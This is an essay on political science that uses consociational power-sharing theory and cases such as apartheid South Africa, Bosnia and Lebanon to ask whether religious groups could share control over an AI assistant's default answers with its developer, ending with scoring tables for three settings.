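A government can adopt many of the outward forms of power-sharing while keeping power for itself. South Africa's 1983 constitution added separate chambers of parliament for Indian citizens and for those the state classified as Coloured, mostly people of mixed ancestry, alongside the existing white chamber. It gave the Black majority no chamber and no vote.

Lijphart rejected the comparison with his own model. *Power-Sharing in Südafrika* (Bogaards 2003) summarizes the four main faults Lijphart found. The constitution excluded the Black majority, and it gave Coloured and Indian representatives no effective veto. The state assigned people to racial categories when it should have let groups organize themselves. The constitution also entrenched white dominance, particularly that of the National Party and the Afrikaners. Other scholars called it "sham consociationalism".

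The rules kept the government in control. The white chamber had 178 members, the Coloured chamber 85 and the Indian chamber 45. When the chambers disagreed, the president could refer the bill to a council on which the National Party and its appointees had a majority. The president also decided which subjects counted as a group's "own affairs". In the 1984 elections, after a boycott campaign, only about 30 percent of registered Coloured voters and 20 percent of registered Indian voters took part.

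No AI company does anything comparable to apartheid, but a developer could easily repeat parts of this design. It might divide its users into Christians, Muslims, Hindus and others, pick a spokesman for each group, and decide which subjects they may discuss. It could then point to a diverse council while deciding every disputed question itself. Low participation in such a council would be hard to interpret, because people might be indifferent, as most Facebook users apparently were, or they might be refusing to endorse it.

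South Africa's next settlement does better on the four tests. From December 1993 until the April 1994 election, a Transitional Executive Council of the negotiating parties helped oversee the country. The interim constitution then entitled every party with at least 5 percent of the seats to join the cabinet. The parties negotiated these terms with one another, and voters decided which parties qualified.

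### Whether a developer exercises control

Ian Lustick's concept of control helps to separate South Africa's two arrangements. Under control, a dominant segment enforces stability by limiting what the others can do politically, and its interests determine how resources are divided. In a 1979 article, Lustick contrasted this with power-sharing, in which leaders divide resources according to what their segments can all accept.

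An arrangement is probably control rather than power-sharing if the weaker groups never get what they want when it would require a major sacrifice from the stronger one. Peace and a council that represents every group don't distinguish the two, since either system can have them.

A developer isn't a segment, so the term doesn't fit exactly. Its employees may share a political outlook, but the company also wants customers who don't share it, which gives it some reason to be even-handed. It also can't stop users from organizing against it by banning parties and jailing their leaders, as South Africa's government did. The term would fit better if one segment captured the developer, for example if a government required a national assistant to follow the majority's religion.

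### Bosnia's High Representative

Bosnia is closer to the AI case in one respect, because its ruler stands outside all the segments. The Dayton peace agreement of 1995 divided power among Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, who each elect one member of the presidency and can block decisions that threaten their vital interests. Dayton also created a High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the civilian side of the peace. In December 1997 the governments and organizations supervising the agreement decided that he could impose laws and dismiss elected officials.

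High Representatives have used these powers freely. Carlos Westendorp imposed a national flag in 1998, after Bosnia's politicians failed to agree on one. Paddy Ashdown removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials on one day in 2004. In a 2003 article, Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin compared the office to British rule in India.

An outside ruler can end a deadlock but also gives leaders less reason to compromise. A Bosnian politician who expected the High Representative to impose a law could oppose it to the end, impress his own voters, and still get its benefits. Group leaders could treat an AI developer the same way. If a bishop knows that the company will settle the AI's default on abortion whatever he does, he loses nothing by refusing every compromise.

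Who defines the groups is also a problem in Bosnia. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish. The constitution barred both from the presidency because they belonged to none of the three main groups. A council for AI norms with a fixed list of seats would likewise exclude people who belong to none of the listed groups.

The High Representative has two advantages over a developer as a neutral arbiter. He earns nothing from the decisions he imposes, whereas a developer can lose sales when an answer annoys a large group. Outside governments can also replace him, but users cannot replace a company's chief executive.

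### Why a promise to share power may not hold

Suppose a developer promised in good faith to let a council of groups decide its assistant's defaults on religion. The promise would be weak if the developer could withdraw it with little consequence once it became inconvenient. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is common at the end of civil wars, when each side fears that if it disarms, the other will seize everything.

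Wantchekon (2000), in *Credible Power-Sharing Agreements*, models the problem with two parties that agree to divide power after an election. Let g be the total value of holding office, s the share that the agreement gives a party, p the probability of success if it tries to take everything, and c the penalty for trying. The party keeps its word if

s × g ≥ p × g − c

If g is 100 and p is 0.9, trying to take everything is worth 90 minus the penalty. A party entitled to 60 will keep the agreement if the penalty is at least 30. A party entitled to 40 has more to gain by cheating, so for it the penalty has to be at least 50. Both parties must be willing to keep the agreement, so it needs a penalty of 50. (Wantchekon's final formula uses the larger party's share, which gives only 30.)

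In the model, the penalty comes from forces that both parties help create before the election, and it is zero if only one party contributes. Wantchekon compares these contributions to an exchange of hostages. In South Africa, the African National Congress dissolved its armed wing in return for joint control of the army, and by 1995 eleven of its former fighters were generals.

With AI, the developer already controls the model, so p is close to 1. If control is worth 100 and the promised council would take away 30 of that, the penalty for abolishing the council must be at least 30 to deter the developer. An ethics board that the developer funds and can dissolve doesn't add to the penalty. Meta's irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board adds less than it may seem to, because the Board keeps the money whether or not Meta follows its rulings. A deposit that Meta would lose if it disobeyed the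 Board would be closer to a hostage.

The model also implies that a developer has little reason to make the promise at all. Wantchekon's parties share power because each must get at least as much from the agreement as it would from disorder. He concludes that minorities without political resources are unlikely to get power-sharing. Most AI users lack such resources, since they have no army, no votes in the company and no easy way to disrupt the service.

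Wantchekon's evidence comes from Caroline Hartzell's 1999 study of 23 negotiated civil war settlements. Settlements were more likely to last five years if they included provisions such as balanced armed forces, proportional elections and redistribution. These provisions raised the estimated chance of stability by about 30 percent. An outside guarantor raised it by about 22 percent, but that estimate could easily be due to chance because the study covered so few cases.

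Some AI companies have given outsiders powers that would be awkward to take back. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its board. This constrains investors, but the trustees choose their own successors and represent no group of users. Anthropic has also said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

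### What constraints on rulers achieve

If groups can't get a share of the decision, they may still be able to limit what the developer does with it. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2016), in *Powersharing and Democratic Survival*, studied 180 countries from 1975 to 2010 and found that limits on rulers were the most reliable protection for democracy. They sorted 19 institutions into three types:

- Inclusive institutions, such as grand coalitions, reserved seats and mutual vetoes, give groups a part in central decisions.
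- Dispersive institutions give powers such as taxation and policing to regions.
- Constraining institutions, such as judicial review, secure tenure for judges and protection of religious freedom, limit what anyone in power can do.

Only constraining institutions helped democracies survive whether or not the country had recently had a civil war. Inclusive institutions, which cover much of what Lijphart recommends, helped only after a civil war. Dispersive institutions made democracies less stable after a civil war and had no systematic effect otherwise.

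A council of faiths that helps write an assistant's defaults would be an inclusive institution, while an independent body that could overrule the developer when its assistant mistreated members of a minority would be a constraining one. The study gives more support to the independent body, because AI users have not recently fought a civil war with one another. Such a body would also require less of the groups, because a single user can bring a complaint without the backing of any segment.

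Applying these findings about countries to a developer is a big stretch, because Graham and colleagues measured whether elected governments survived, and a developer isn't an elected government. They also relied mainly on rules as written. They list Singapore as an example of strong constraints, although the same party has governed it since 1959. A developer could likewise publish an excellent charter of user rights and seldom lose a case under it. Their constraining category also includes bans on ethnic parties, which would rule out some of the organizations that Lijphart's system depends on.

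### Exit, law and outside pressure

Dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot, so this criticism of developers may seem too severe. Ovadya and colleagues agree that people should make most choices for themselves, but they argue that switching is harder than it looks, particularly once a system is part of someone's phone or workplace software. It is also hard to leave an assistant that has kept two years of someone's conversations.

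Users' threat to leave can serve as the penalty in Wantchekon's model. If the developer gains 30 by abandoning a promise and loses 5 for each 1 percent of users who leave, at least 6 percent must leave to cancel the gain. Few people would leave over a single default, and Facebook kept growing after it abolished the votes. Organizations have more leverage. If a chain of Catholic hospitals and a few hundred Catholic schools threatened to cancel their contracts together, a developer would probably listen. But their success would depend on how much they spend, so poorer groups couldn't do the same.

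Law is a stronger constraint than user votes. When Schrage announced the review that led to the end of Facebook's votes, he cited a US Federal Trade Commission settlement requiring regular privacy audits and a separate audit by Ireland's data protection regulator. He had a point, since the commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order based on that settlement. The fine was about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue, far more than any user vote cost the company.

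Regulators have also changed how chatbots behave. Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT blocked there for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

Ovadya and colleagues accept that regulation is crucial but don't think it's enough. Governments are often slow, some are undemocratic, and each has authority over only part of a developer's users. Law also does more to forbid harm than to settle what an assistant should say about abortion. Law could still help with the commitment problem, because courts enforce contracts. If a developer signed an agreement with several religious bodies that required it to pay damages for changing a setting without their consent,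 breaking that promise would be much more expensive than breaking one made in a blog post.

Real power-sharing has often depended on outside pressure as well. In his 2005 book *Imposing Power-Sharing*, the historian Michael Kerr argued that outside powers largely determined whether power-sharing succeeded in Northern Ireland and Lebanon. The 2019 article *Classical Consociational Theory and Recent Consociational Performance* likewise argues that newer cases can't be explained without external factors, along with security and self-determination.

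In 2006 the British government told members of Northern Ireland's suspended assembly that it would stop their pay unless the parties agreed to govern together. The British and Irish governments also made clear that without a deal they would jointly run more of the region's affairs, which unionists especially disliked. The Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin took office together the following year.

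Lebanon's 1989 settlement had a much rougher guarantor, Syria. Wantchekon attributes the settlement's survival largely to 25,000 Syrian soldiers. The earlier arrangement had relied on a divided army with mostly Christian officers and mostly Muslim soldiers. But in return, Syria determined the makeup of the 1990 government and approved appointments to the empty seats in parliament. Syrian troops left in 2005, and by 2008 rival Lebanese factions were fighting in the streets of Beirut.

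An outside enforcer for AI norms would most likely be a government with authority over the developer, which for most of the leading assistants means the United States or China. Either government could make a developer keep its promises to users. It could also take over the decisions itself, as Syria did in Lebanon, which would leave users in other countries under a different ruler they didn't elect.

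## Weighing the results and comparing different settings

The conditions give mixed results. No religion has a majority in the world, which favors sharing power over a global assistant, but the assistant's users don't form segments and its developer keeps the final say. The overall answer depends on how much weight each result gets. Lijphart and his critics argued about this for decades, mainly because he never said that any of his conditions had to be met.

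### What a failed condition proves

Lijphart says his nine conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for power-sharing to succeed. In a passage Knappskog quotes, he even allows that it can succeed where most or all of them are missing. The Dutch political scientist M.P.C.M. van Schendelen objected in 1984 that, if so, they are not conditions at all.

The objection that Lijphart's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient is less damaging than it sounds, because he defended them as claims about probability. Smoking is also neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, since some nonsmokers get it and most smokers don't, but it makes the disease much more likely.

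Invented figures can illustrate such a claim. Suppose countries make 100 attempts at power-sharing and 30 succeed. A condition is present in 24 of the successes and in 35 of the 70 failures. Attempts with the condition succeed 24 times out of 59, or 41 percent of the time. Attempts without it succeed 6 times out of 41, or 15 percent. A country that lacks the condition is much less likely to succeed, but success is still possible.

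Nobody has real figures of this kind for the nine conditions. Taylor (1992), in *South Africa*, points out that Lijphart's 1977 book graphs the "probability of success" of power-sharing and of British-style majority rule but doesn't discuss how to measure that probability. Taylor also argues that a probability requires an infinite number of cases. This goes too far, because insurers estimate probabilities from limited records.

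In practice, there are too few countries to compare every combination of conditions. Nine conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart, in *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, cite two lists of countries that scholars have linked to power-sharing, one with 39 countries and one with 44. Even these lists may include too many countries, because Paul Dixon, who compiled the longer one, accuses scholars of loosening the definition to get more cases.

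Brighid Brooks Kelly used data on 88 countries and found that power-sharing did most for lasting peace when combined with incentives for cross-cutting divisions and shared loyalties. This gives some support to Lijphart's condition on loyalties. Bogaards and colleagues doubt that large statistical studies can contribute as much to a field built on case studies as their supporters hope. AI norm-setting has no past cases to count, so any probability would be a guess based on countries.

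### Predicting results and encouraging leaders

Bogaards traces the dispute to an unresolved conflict within the theory. If circumstances decide whether power-sharing works, researchers can use them to predict the result, but leaders in an unpromising country have no reason to try. If determined leaders can make it work anywhere, the theory is encouraging but predicts very little. Lijphart wanted the theory both to predict results and to encourage leaders, but the more he emphasized one aim, the less he could claim to achieve the other.

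Northern Ireland's first power-sharing government collapsed in 1974 after five months. The next year Lijphart judged the region unfit for power-sharing and recommended partition, but by 1995 he had changed his mind. If local leaders had taken his 1975 judgment as final, they would have had no reason to negotiate the agreement they reached in 1998.

Lustick (1997), in *Lijphart, Lakatos, and Consociationalism*, considers such flexibility a fault. He accuses Lijphart of using an "impressionistic" method that sacrifices precision to keep the theory attractive. Lijphart himself had used that word in 1985 about judging how divided a society is, and added that social science had no better method yet. Lustick also noticed that the 1977 book gave cross-cutting divisions their own subheading among the conditions, though Lijphart later denied that he had meant them as a favorable condition.

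Lijphart replied in 2002 that his revisions were improvements and that his critics had contributed nothing to solving the measurement problem. He is right that scholars should be free to change their minds, and Northern Ireland had also changed, with a much smaller Protestant majority by 1995. But he doesn't answer the most serious part of Lustick's charge, which is that no result can count against the theory if the scorer can adjust any score once the result is known.

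Anyone scoring an AI system can avoid some of this by writing down the scores and the reasons for them before the groups start negotiating. It also helps to write down what a low score would change. Taylor cites the political scientist David Laitin, who observed that Lijphart's scores didn't affect Lijphart's recommendations. There is little point in calculating a total score if the developer would set up the same council whether it was high or low.

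Bogaards suggests studying leaders' behavior instead of their circumstances. For AI, this would mean asking what a particular bishop would gain by signing an agreement on an assistant's answers, and who would attack him for it. Knowing this would probably predict his decision better than Lijphart's nine conditions. But most groups of AI users have no leaders to study in this way.

According to Knappskog, Bogaards also complains that Lijphart doesn't separate what helps leaders start sharing power from what helps them continue. With AI, the two could easily differ. A public scandal might push a developer into setting up a council of faiths, but would do little to keep the council going once the press lost interest.

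### Pappalardo's shorter list

In a 1981 article, *The Conditions for Consociational Democracy*, the political scientist Adriano Pappalardo rejected most of Lijphart's conditions. According to Knappskog's summary, Pappalardo found no evidence that a balance among many groups makes leaders more moderate. He thought that many parties make negotiations chaotic and that external threats can backfire. He also thought that cross-cutting divisions can do harm, because a segment whose members disagree among themselves will have leaders who don't really represent it.

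Pappalardo kept only two conditions. The segments must be stable in size relative to one another, and leaders must dominate followers who defer to them and spend their lives inside the segment's organizations. He regards power-sharing as a pact among minorities that are neither willing nor able to change the distribution of power. A shrinking segment fears for its position and may stop cooperating, which breaks the pact.

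Stability explains some cases well. Lebanon's power-sharing bargain became much harder to defend once Muslims probably outnumbered Christians. In Northern Ireland, Sinn Féin became the largest party for the first time in 2022. The Democratic Unionists then kept the government from forming for almost two years, but they cited post-Brexit trade rules, so losing first place may have been only part of their reason. Belgium is evidence against Pappalardo. Flanders overtook Wallonia economically after the Second World War, yet power-sharing between the language groups expanded.

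Switzerland is a problem for the condition on deference. Any 50,000 Swiss citizens can force a referendum on a new law, so leaders can't assume that the public will accept what they agree on. That seems to make them more cooperative, because a party left out of a deal can campaign against it and win. Followers' power to overturn a bargain may therefore be no obstacle if every leader knows about that power in advance.

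A worldwide assistant does even worse on Pappalardo's list than on Lijphart's, because the makeup of its users changes quickly and they defer to nobody. His list is also harder for a developer to satisfy. A developer could limit the number of groups taking part, but it can't make their members obedient, and most people wouldn't want it to.

### Two countries with similar scores

In his 1985 book, Lijphart rated six countries on a five-point scale for each condition. Belgium scored no better than apartheid South Africa, partly because it had a Dutch-speaking majority. Yet in 1981 Lijphart had called Belgium the most thorough example of power-sharing anywhere. Knappskog remarks that the comparison could justify pessimism about Belgium as easily as optimism about South Africa.

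The scores did not predict that the two countries would later diverge. Belgium still shares power between its language groups. South Africa adopted power-sharing in 1994, but Bogaards recounts that its permanent constitution of 1996 dropped the requirement for a grand coalition, and that the National Party left the government that year.

Part of the explanation is that Lijphart had misjudged the condition he ranked first. He expected free elections to leave South Africa without a majority segment, because ethnic groups such as the Zulus and Xhosas would organize separately. In 1992 Taylor objected that most Africans didn't think of themselves in those terms, and that the African National Congress (ANC) appealed to people of every race. Two years later the ANC won more than 60 percent of the vote. The Inkatha Freedom Party, whose support was mostly Zulu, won 10.5 percent, so Lijphart wasn't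 entirely wrong about ethnic voting, but Taylor was much more accurate.

Later events fit Lijphart's theory better than they fit his score. The ANC could govern alone, and it dominated. When it lost its majority in 2024, it formed a coalition with its main opponents within weeks. The condition seems to have worked roughly as he said it would, but he had applied it to the wrong groups.

Others had political reasons for preferring the ethnic count. Price notes in *The Political Economy Of Growth And Democracy* that the white ruling party had claimed for over a decade that South Africa had no real majority because it was a country of cultural minorities. *Colonial Genealogies of Pluralism* argues that theories like Lijphart's helped people describe apartheid's racial hierarchy as a difference of identity. This made the exclusion of most of the population look like a problem of balancing small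 groups.

In 2001 Lijphart suggested that the ANC was so diverse that its factions might count as separate parties, which would have restored the balance he had predicted. Bogaards calls this wishful thinking, and it is an extreme example of choosing a division because it gives the desired count. The best protection against this is to choose the division before counting and to ask whether the people on both sides organize and vote along it.

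### Scoring three AI settings

To compare AI settings in the same way, we can score each condition from −2 (very unfavorable) to +2 (very favorable), with 0 for mixed results or a lack of evidence. The dispute is over how the assistant should discuss abortion by default, so we group people by religion, including those with no religion. In the table, we replace geographical concentration with whether each group can have its own rules.

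The first setting is one developer's default for users all over the world, with ChatGPT as the example.

Apertus, the Swiss public model, comes next, assuming its users resemble Swiss residents. But many residents use commercial assistants instead, and people elsewhere can use Apertus. Its makers published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone with the skills and equipment can change it. They also wrote a charter of values for its answers on controversial subjects, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. In a small survey described in their 2025 technical report, Swiss residents largely agreed with the charter's principles.

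That survey is useful to the developers, but its respondents were not a coalition, because each spoke only for themselves. A sample of 10,000 would measure Swiss opinion more precisely but would have the same problem.

The last setting is hypothetical. Four school networks in one small country share an assistant, which has 400,000 users among their pupils, parents and staff. The Catholic network has 30 percent of the users, the Protestant and secular networks 25 percent each, and the Muslim network 20 percent, so the effective number of groups is about 3.9. Each network has an elected council that can sign agreements for its schools. The four hold a joint contract with the developer, which must pay heavy damages if it changes a shared default without the consent of all four. The Muslim network is the newest and has a fifth less money per pupil than the others. The networks have bargained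 with one another over school funding for twenty years.

| Condition | Worldwide default | Apertus in Switzerland | Four school networks (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No majority segment | +2: Christians, the largest group, are 29 percent of the world | +2: people with no religion, the largest group, are about 36 percent | +2: the largest network has 30 percent |
| Rough equality | −1: access and quality vary widely by country and language, though probably less by religion | +1: gaps between religious groups are probably modest | 0: one network is clearly poorer |
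| Few segments | 0: three large groups, all with deep internal divisions | +1: three large groups, but the largest is unorganized | +2: four |
| Similar size | +1: the three largest are close, the rest much smaller | +1: no group towers over the rest, but several are small | +2: all between 20 and 30 percent |
| Small population | −2: 1.2 billion weekly users | +2: about 9 million residents | +2: 400,000 users |
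| External dangers | 0: fear of AI accidents doesn't require agreement on everyday answers | +1: a common interest in not depending on foreign AI companies | 0: none |
| Overarching loyalties | −2: users feel little obligation to one another | +2: strong attachment to Switzerland | +1: one country, but families chose separate schools |
| Own settings for each group | −1: the developer doesn't know users' religion | +1: possible for a group that can adapt the model itself | +2: each network has its own accounts |
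| Tradition of accommodation | −1: only local traditions | +2: a long practice of governing by broad coalition | +1: twenty years of bargaining over funding |
| **Total, equal weights** | **−4** | **13** | **12** |
| **Total, first two conditions doubled** | **−3** | **16** | **14** |

Knappskog reports that Bogaards criticized Lijphart's scoring because it assumed all nine conditions were equally important. Lijphart ranked the first two above the rest but gave no numbers, so doubling their weight is a guess. Doubling doesn't change the order here. Apertus still scores slightly higher than the school networks, and the worldwide default scores far lower than both.

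The narrow lead means very little. Suppose each score is equally likely to be correct, one point too high or one point too low, independently of the others. The variance is then 2/3 for one score, 6 for a total of nine scores, and 12 for the difference between two totals. The typical error in that difference is the square root of 12, or about 3.5 points. A gap of one or two points is smaller than that, while a gap of 16 or 17 is very unlikely to arise by chance. The errors may not be independent, though, because someone who likes the idea of a public model will tend to score it generously on every line.

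Changing the division has a larger effect than changing the weights. If the dispute is about how well Apertus works in each Swiss language, language groups are the obvious ones to count. About 62 percent of residents have German as a main language, 23 percent French and 8 percent Italian, so this division has a majority group and very uneven group sizes. But there are few groups, and an assistant can easily tell them apart.

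| Apertus | By religion | By language |
|---|---|---|
| No majority segment | +2 | −1 |
| Few segments | +1 | +2 |
| Similar size | +1 | −1 |
| Own settings for each group | +1 | +2 |
| Other five conditions | 8 | 8 |
| Total, equal weights | 13 | 10 |
| Total, first two conditions doubled | 16 | 10 |

Apertus now falls behind the school networks on both totals. A lenient scorer could object that German-speaking Swiss are split by religion and canton and don't act as one body. Lijphart treated India's Hindus this way. This one judgment is fairly defensible, and it would raise Apertus's score for having no majority from −1 to +1. Its totals would then be 12 and 14, the same as the networks'.

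The school networks' scores deserve some suspicion too, because whoever invents a setting can give it favorable features. The scores indicate what a promising arrangement would look like, but they aren't evidence that four real school networks would agree to it or that a developer would sign the contract.

### Why a good total can still be misleading

Adding scores lets strength on one condition make up for weakness on another, but in practice it may not. Cyprus had a small population and only two main communities in 1960, yet the Greek Cypriot majority still wanted to govern alone.

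The more serious problem is that the nine scores are meaningful only if segments exist and their leaders share authority. If either condition is missing, the total is meaningless because there is no power-sharing arrangement to assess.

| | Do segments exist? | Do joint decisions bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide default | No | No |
| Apertus in Switzerland | Partly | No |
| Four school networks (hypothetical) | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption |

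The worldwide default fails both tests, so its +2 for having no majority reflects only the sizes of groups that don't bargain with one another, and even a total of +10 would have been just as uninformative.

Apertus has the highest total when we count by religion, but it isn't a case of power-sharing either. Switzerland's language groups have their own newspapers and broadcasters, but the main parties compete across the language regions. Its religious groups are looser still, and the share of people with no religion rose from about 11 percent in 2000 to 36 percent. The Apertus team wrote the charter, and no church or canton can veto a change to it. The high score mostly reflects Switzerland, whose leaders do share power, not how Apertus makes decisions.

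Apertus lets groups download and retrain the model, which commercial assistants usually don't. A Catholic school association that disliked its answers on abortion could train its own version, and the developers couldn't take back the downloaded copy. This resembles Lijphart's segmental autonomy, and is more secure than a setting that a company can withdraw. But it suits groups with money and technical staff, and it lets them avoid a joint decision without giving them any part in making it.

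The school networks pass both tests, but only because they were described that way. They would still have to keep their members. *Consociational Democracy*, Cobb's dissertation, discusses Val Lorwin's view that people in the European cases could leave their segment at almost any time, by reading an opposition newspaper or splitting their vote. Because leaving was easy, leaders relied on strong organizations to keep people in. A school can keep its members better than a chatbot could, since moving a child to another school is a lot of trouble. Even so, a network that lost half its pupils would struggle to defend its veto.

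### What a low score doesn't justify

The worldwide default's score of −4 is not an argument for letting users decide by majority vote, because the table doesn't score majority voting. In Lijphart's 1977 graph, which lacks a proper scale, the chances of power-sharing eventually fall as a society becomes more divided, but the chances of majority rule fall faster. Power-sharing could therefore have poor prospects in a very divided society and still be the better choice.

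Even when no segment is a majority, majority voting by the users of a global assistant could impose a default on abortion that many people reject. Christians and Muslims together are about 54 percent of the world's population. If most of them voted for a default that condemned abortion, it could be imposed on everyone else, including the Christians and Muslims who disagreed. They don't vote as blocs, so this may not happen.

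However, Lijphart overstated the case against majority rule. Taylor quotes his 1977 claim that plural societies could realistically choose only between consociational democracy and "no democracy at all". South Africa gave up its compulsory coalition and went on holding free elections, even though one party won all of them for thirty years. Majority rule worked better there than Lijphart had feared, so it needs to be assessed on its own merits for AI too.

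A low score doesn't justify leaving everything to the developer either. It suggests that organized groups would have trouble reaching and keeping an agreement, but it doesn't show whether the developer's staff would make good decisions about religion or sex. Doctors who can't agree on a treatment wouldn't normally let the company selling the drug decide. Complaints bodies, citizens' panels and a choice of assistants can all limit the developer without requiring a pact between segments.

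Some low scores can also be raised. Knappskog notes Bogaards's point that people can alter the favorable conditions through political design. A developer could invest more in neglected languages and let religious schools or associations register their members for separate settings. If these changes raised the scores for equality and separate settings from −1 to +1 each, the worldwide total would rise from −4 to 0. The developer can't do much about the size of the population or the users' indifference to one another. It could make its agreements binding immediately, but that would not raise the total.
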